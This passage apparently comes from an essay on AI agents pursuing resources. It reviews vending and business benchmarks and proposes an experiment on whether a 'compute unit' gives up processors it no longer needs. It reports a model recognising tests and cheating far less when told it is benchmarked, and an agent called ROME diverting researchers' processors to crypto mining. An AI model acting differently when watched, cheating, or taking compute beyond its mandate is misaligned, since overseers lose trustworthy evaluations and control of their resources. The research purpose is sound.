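An agent's behavior in a simulation is weaker evidence if the agent knows it is in one. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 spent a simulated year running a vending machine and wondering whether it was in a test. It recalled details from a paper about the benchmark, and it took a supplier's collapse for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it finished 12th. A model that suspects its suppliers are imaginary may have little reason to buy in bulk, so the low score doesn't show that Fable 5.2 would be equally restrained with a real vending machine.

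An agent can also look more honest when it suspects it is being tested. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work, which took only a couple of days, tentative. Still, a drop that large means that a compute unit might return its idle processors in a test but keep them in a real firm.

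A test with real money removes some of this doubt. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from actual customers. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The agents had bank accounts, debit cards and the ability to create further agents.

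All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, though it made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales in total but lost about $203 each, and Gemini's made one sale and lost about $256 each. The agent that did the least therefore lost the least. This is some evidence against the expectation that an agent told to maximize a resource will grab everything within reach, but 77 hours is a short time, and the rules also prohibited unsolicited messages to customers. A compute unit scored on the processors it acquired would not have the same incentive to do little, because each purchase would raise its score.

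### A manager that gave in

An agent can also be too weakly committed to its job. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of small shops in the company's offices. Claudius had been selling things at a loss and giving too many away, so in the project's second phase Anthropic and Andon Labs gave it a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash set sales targets, received regular reports, and in one message ordered Claudius to get approval for all financial decisions and never to price anything below a 50% margin.

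Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it refused more than a hundred. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole sale, where a discount would have given up only part of it. Anthropic thinks the shops may have become profitable despite Seymour Cash's management.

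Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful led the agents to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This is a simpler explanation for the fewer discounts and more refunds than a unit improving one number at the expense of another. The manager also ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Some nights the two spent hours exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", a topic unrelated to either job.

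A newspaper's staff later tried a similar arrangement, with one agent running a kiosk and another acting as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon ruined. Such buying would be alarming in a compute unit, but these agents were mostly giving people what they asked for.

This weakness would affect the clinic firm's units differently. The security unit sometimes has to refuse requests, and a receptionist with a sad story might talk it into an exception. The compute unit's mandate would lead it to buy more processors, and so would its eagerness to please, because its colleagues mainly ask it for processors. A manager's leniency in a vending business is therefore no reason to expect restraint from the compute unit, which needs it most.

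Project Vend also had a specialist that worked well, an agent called Clothius that designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. Many of these made a decent profit. Anthropic credits this partly to the clear division of work between the two agents, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. Anthropic also found that making Claudius follow a procedure, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them, helped more than pressure from the manager did.

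The vending simulations and the office shops differ in too many ways for us to know why their agents behaved differently. Seymour Cash ran on older models, and its customers were real colleagues who enjoyed talking the agents into bad deals. It also wasn't told that only one number counted. Any of these differences could have made it softer than the agents that invented price quotes.

Agents can also take resources without being assigned to acquire them. In 2025, while researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba were training an agent called ROME, it diverted some of their processors to mining cryptocurrency. A firm that monitored only its compute unit could miss a case like that.

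### The same unit, with and without a reason

An experiment on the compute unit would independently vary whether its prompt gives patients' waits as the reason for buying compute and whether the firm still needs what the unit buys. The units with and without a reason would have the same model, tools and budget. They would also see the same messages and usage figures, so that narrow roles would not be mixed with missing information as they were in Shen and colleagues' groups.

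Suppose each simulated run lasts 26 weeks. The booking software begins on 100 processors, which the compute unit rents on four-week contracts. In half the runs, the product team releases a version in week 13 that does the same work on ten processors. The team announces this to the whole firm, but nobody writes to the unit about its contracts or changes its prompt. By week 20 every contract from before the release has expired, so if the unit still has more than ten processors, it chose to rent the extra ones after the release.

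A test of whether a unit is attached to its processors works better if the software becomes more efficient than if the firm gives up on patients, as it did when it started selling chairs. If the owners abandoned the clinics, a unit that cared about shorter waits might have a reason to keep its processors, perhaps to offer them to another booking service. An experimenter would have trouble telling this loyalty to patients from an attachment to processors. But if more efficient software keeps waits just as short with ten processors as they were with 100, loyalty to patients gives the unit no reason to keep the other 90.

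| Processors in week 20, after the need has fallen to ten | Told only to acquire compute | Also told why | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version cuts back | 100 | 100 | The unit pursues compute even when it has the reason |
| Only the version with a reason cuts back | 100 | 10 | The wording of the mandate is at fault |
| Both versions cut back | 10 | 10 | The model supplies the missing reason itself |

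Real results would be less tidy, so the runs in which the need continues provide a baseline. Suppose units told only to acquire compute hold an average of 120 processors when the firm needs 100, and 110 when it needs ten. They have given up ten in response to the change. If units also given a reason hold 105 and 25, they have given up 80. The difference of 70 is the effect of stating the purpose. Shen and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of working in a group.

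A unit might keep its processors because it overlooked the announcement. To check, the researchers could copy each unit at the end of its run and ask the copy how many processors the booking software needs. If the copy answers "ten" while the unit is renting 100, the unit knew about the change and didn't act on it, much like Krishnan's agents after the fifth round. If it answers "100", the unit needs better information before anyone can judge what it is pursuing.

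The experiment should also test for the opposite mistake, because a unit that gives up its processors at the first hint of change would look excellent here but cause outages in a real firm. In some runs, the product team should therefore announce an efficient version and withdraw it the next day because of a bug. A sensible unit would keep enough processors for the old software, or ask the coordinator before releasing any.

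A separate comparison could test the effect of scoring by giving half of the units an extra sentence, modeled on Vending-Bench's, saying that the firm will judge them solely on how many processors they have under contract. If a unit given a reason cuts back without a score but keeps all its processors with one, the coordinator should address the score before rewriting the rest of the prompt.

The experiment could also look for goal displacement in Merton's sense, in which units start with a purpose and lose sight of it over time. The researchers would tell the units the reason for their job, let them keep notes, and introduce the efficient software in week 3 of some runs and week 23 of others, allowing the same number of weeks afterwards. If the units cut back promptly when the software arrived in week 3 but not when it arrived in week 23, something in the intervening months had made them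 less likely to treat the processors as a means of helping the patients. Deleting the notes in some of the late runs would show whether the notes had kept the old priorities in place. The test that Lalitha and Claude propose uses single pieces of writing, which leave no time for such a change.

Krishnan's failed scenarios suggest that the way the news is presented matters. If the announcement reads "we have 90 processors too many", almost any model will probably return them, and the experiment will only have tested whether the model understood the announcement. The news should arrive as it would in a firm, in a product update among other messages, with the usage figures falling over the following days. A model like Fable 5.2 may still suspect a test, so after the simulation the researchers could repeat a few versions on a real cloud account, with five cheap machines instead of 100 processors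 and a need that falls to one.

The researchers could test the reliability unit in a similar way. The firm would tell it either just to prevent outages on an old booking server, or to prevent them so that receptionists can make appointments. The firm would then move every clinic to a new server. A month later, the researchers would check whether the unit was still paying for backups of the old server, which nobody used.
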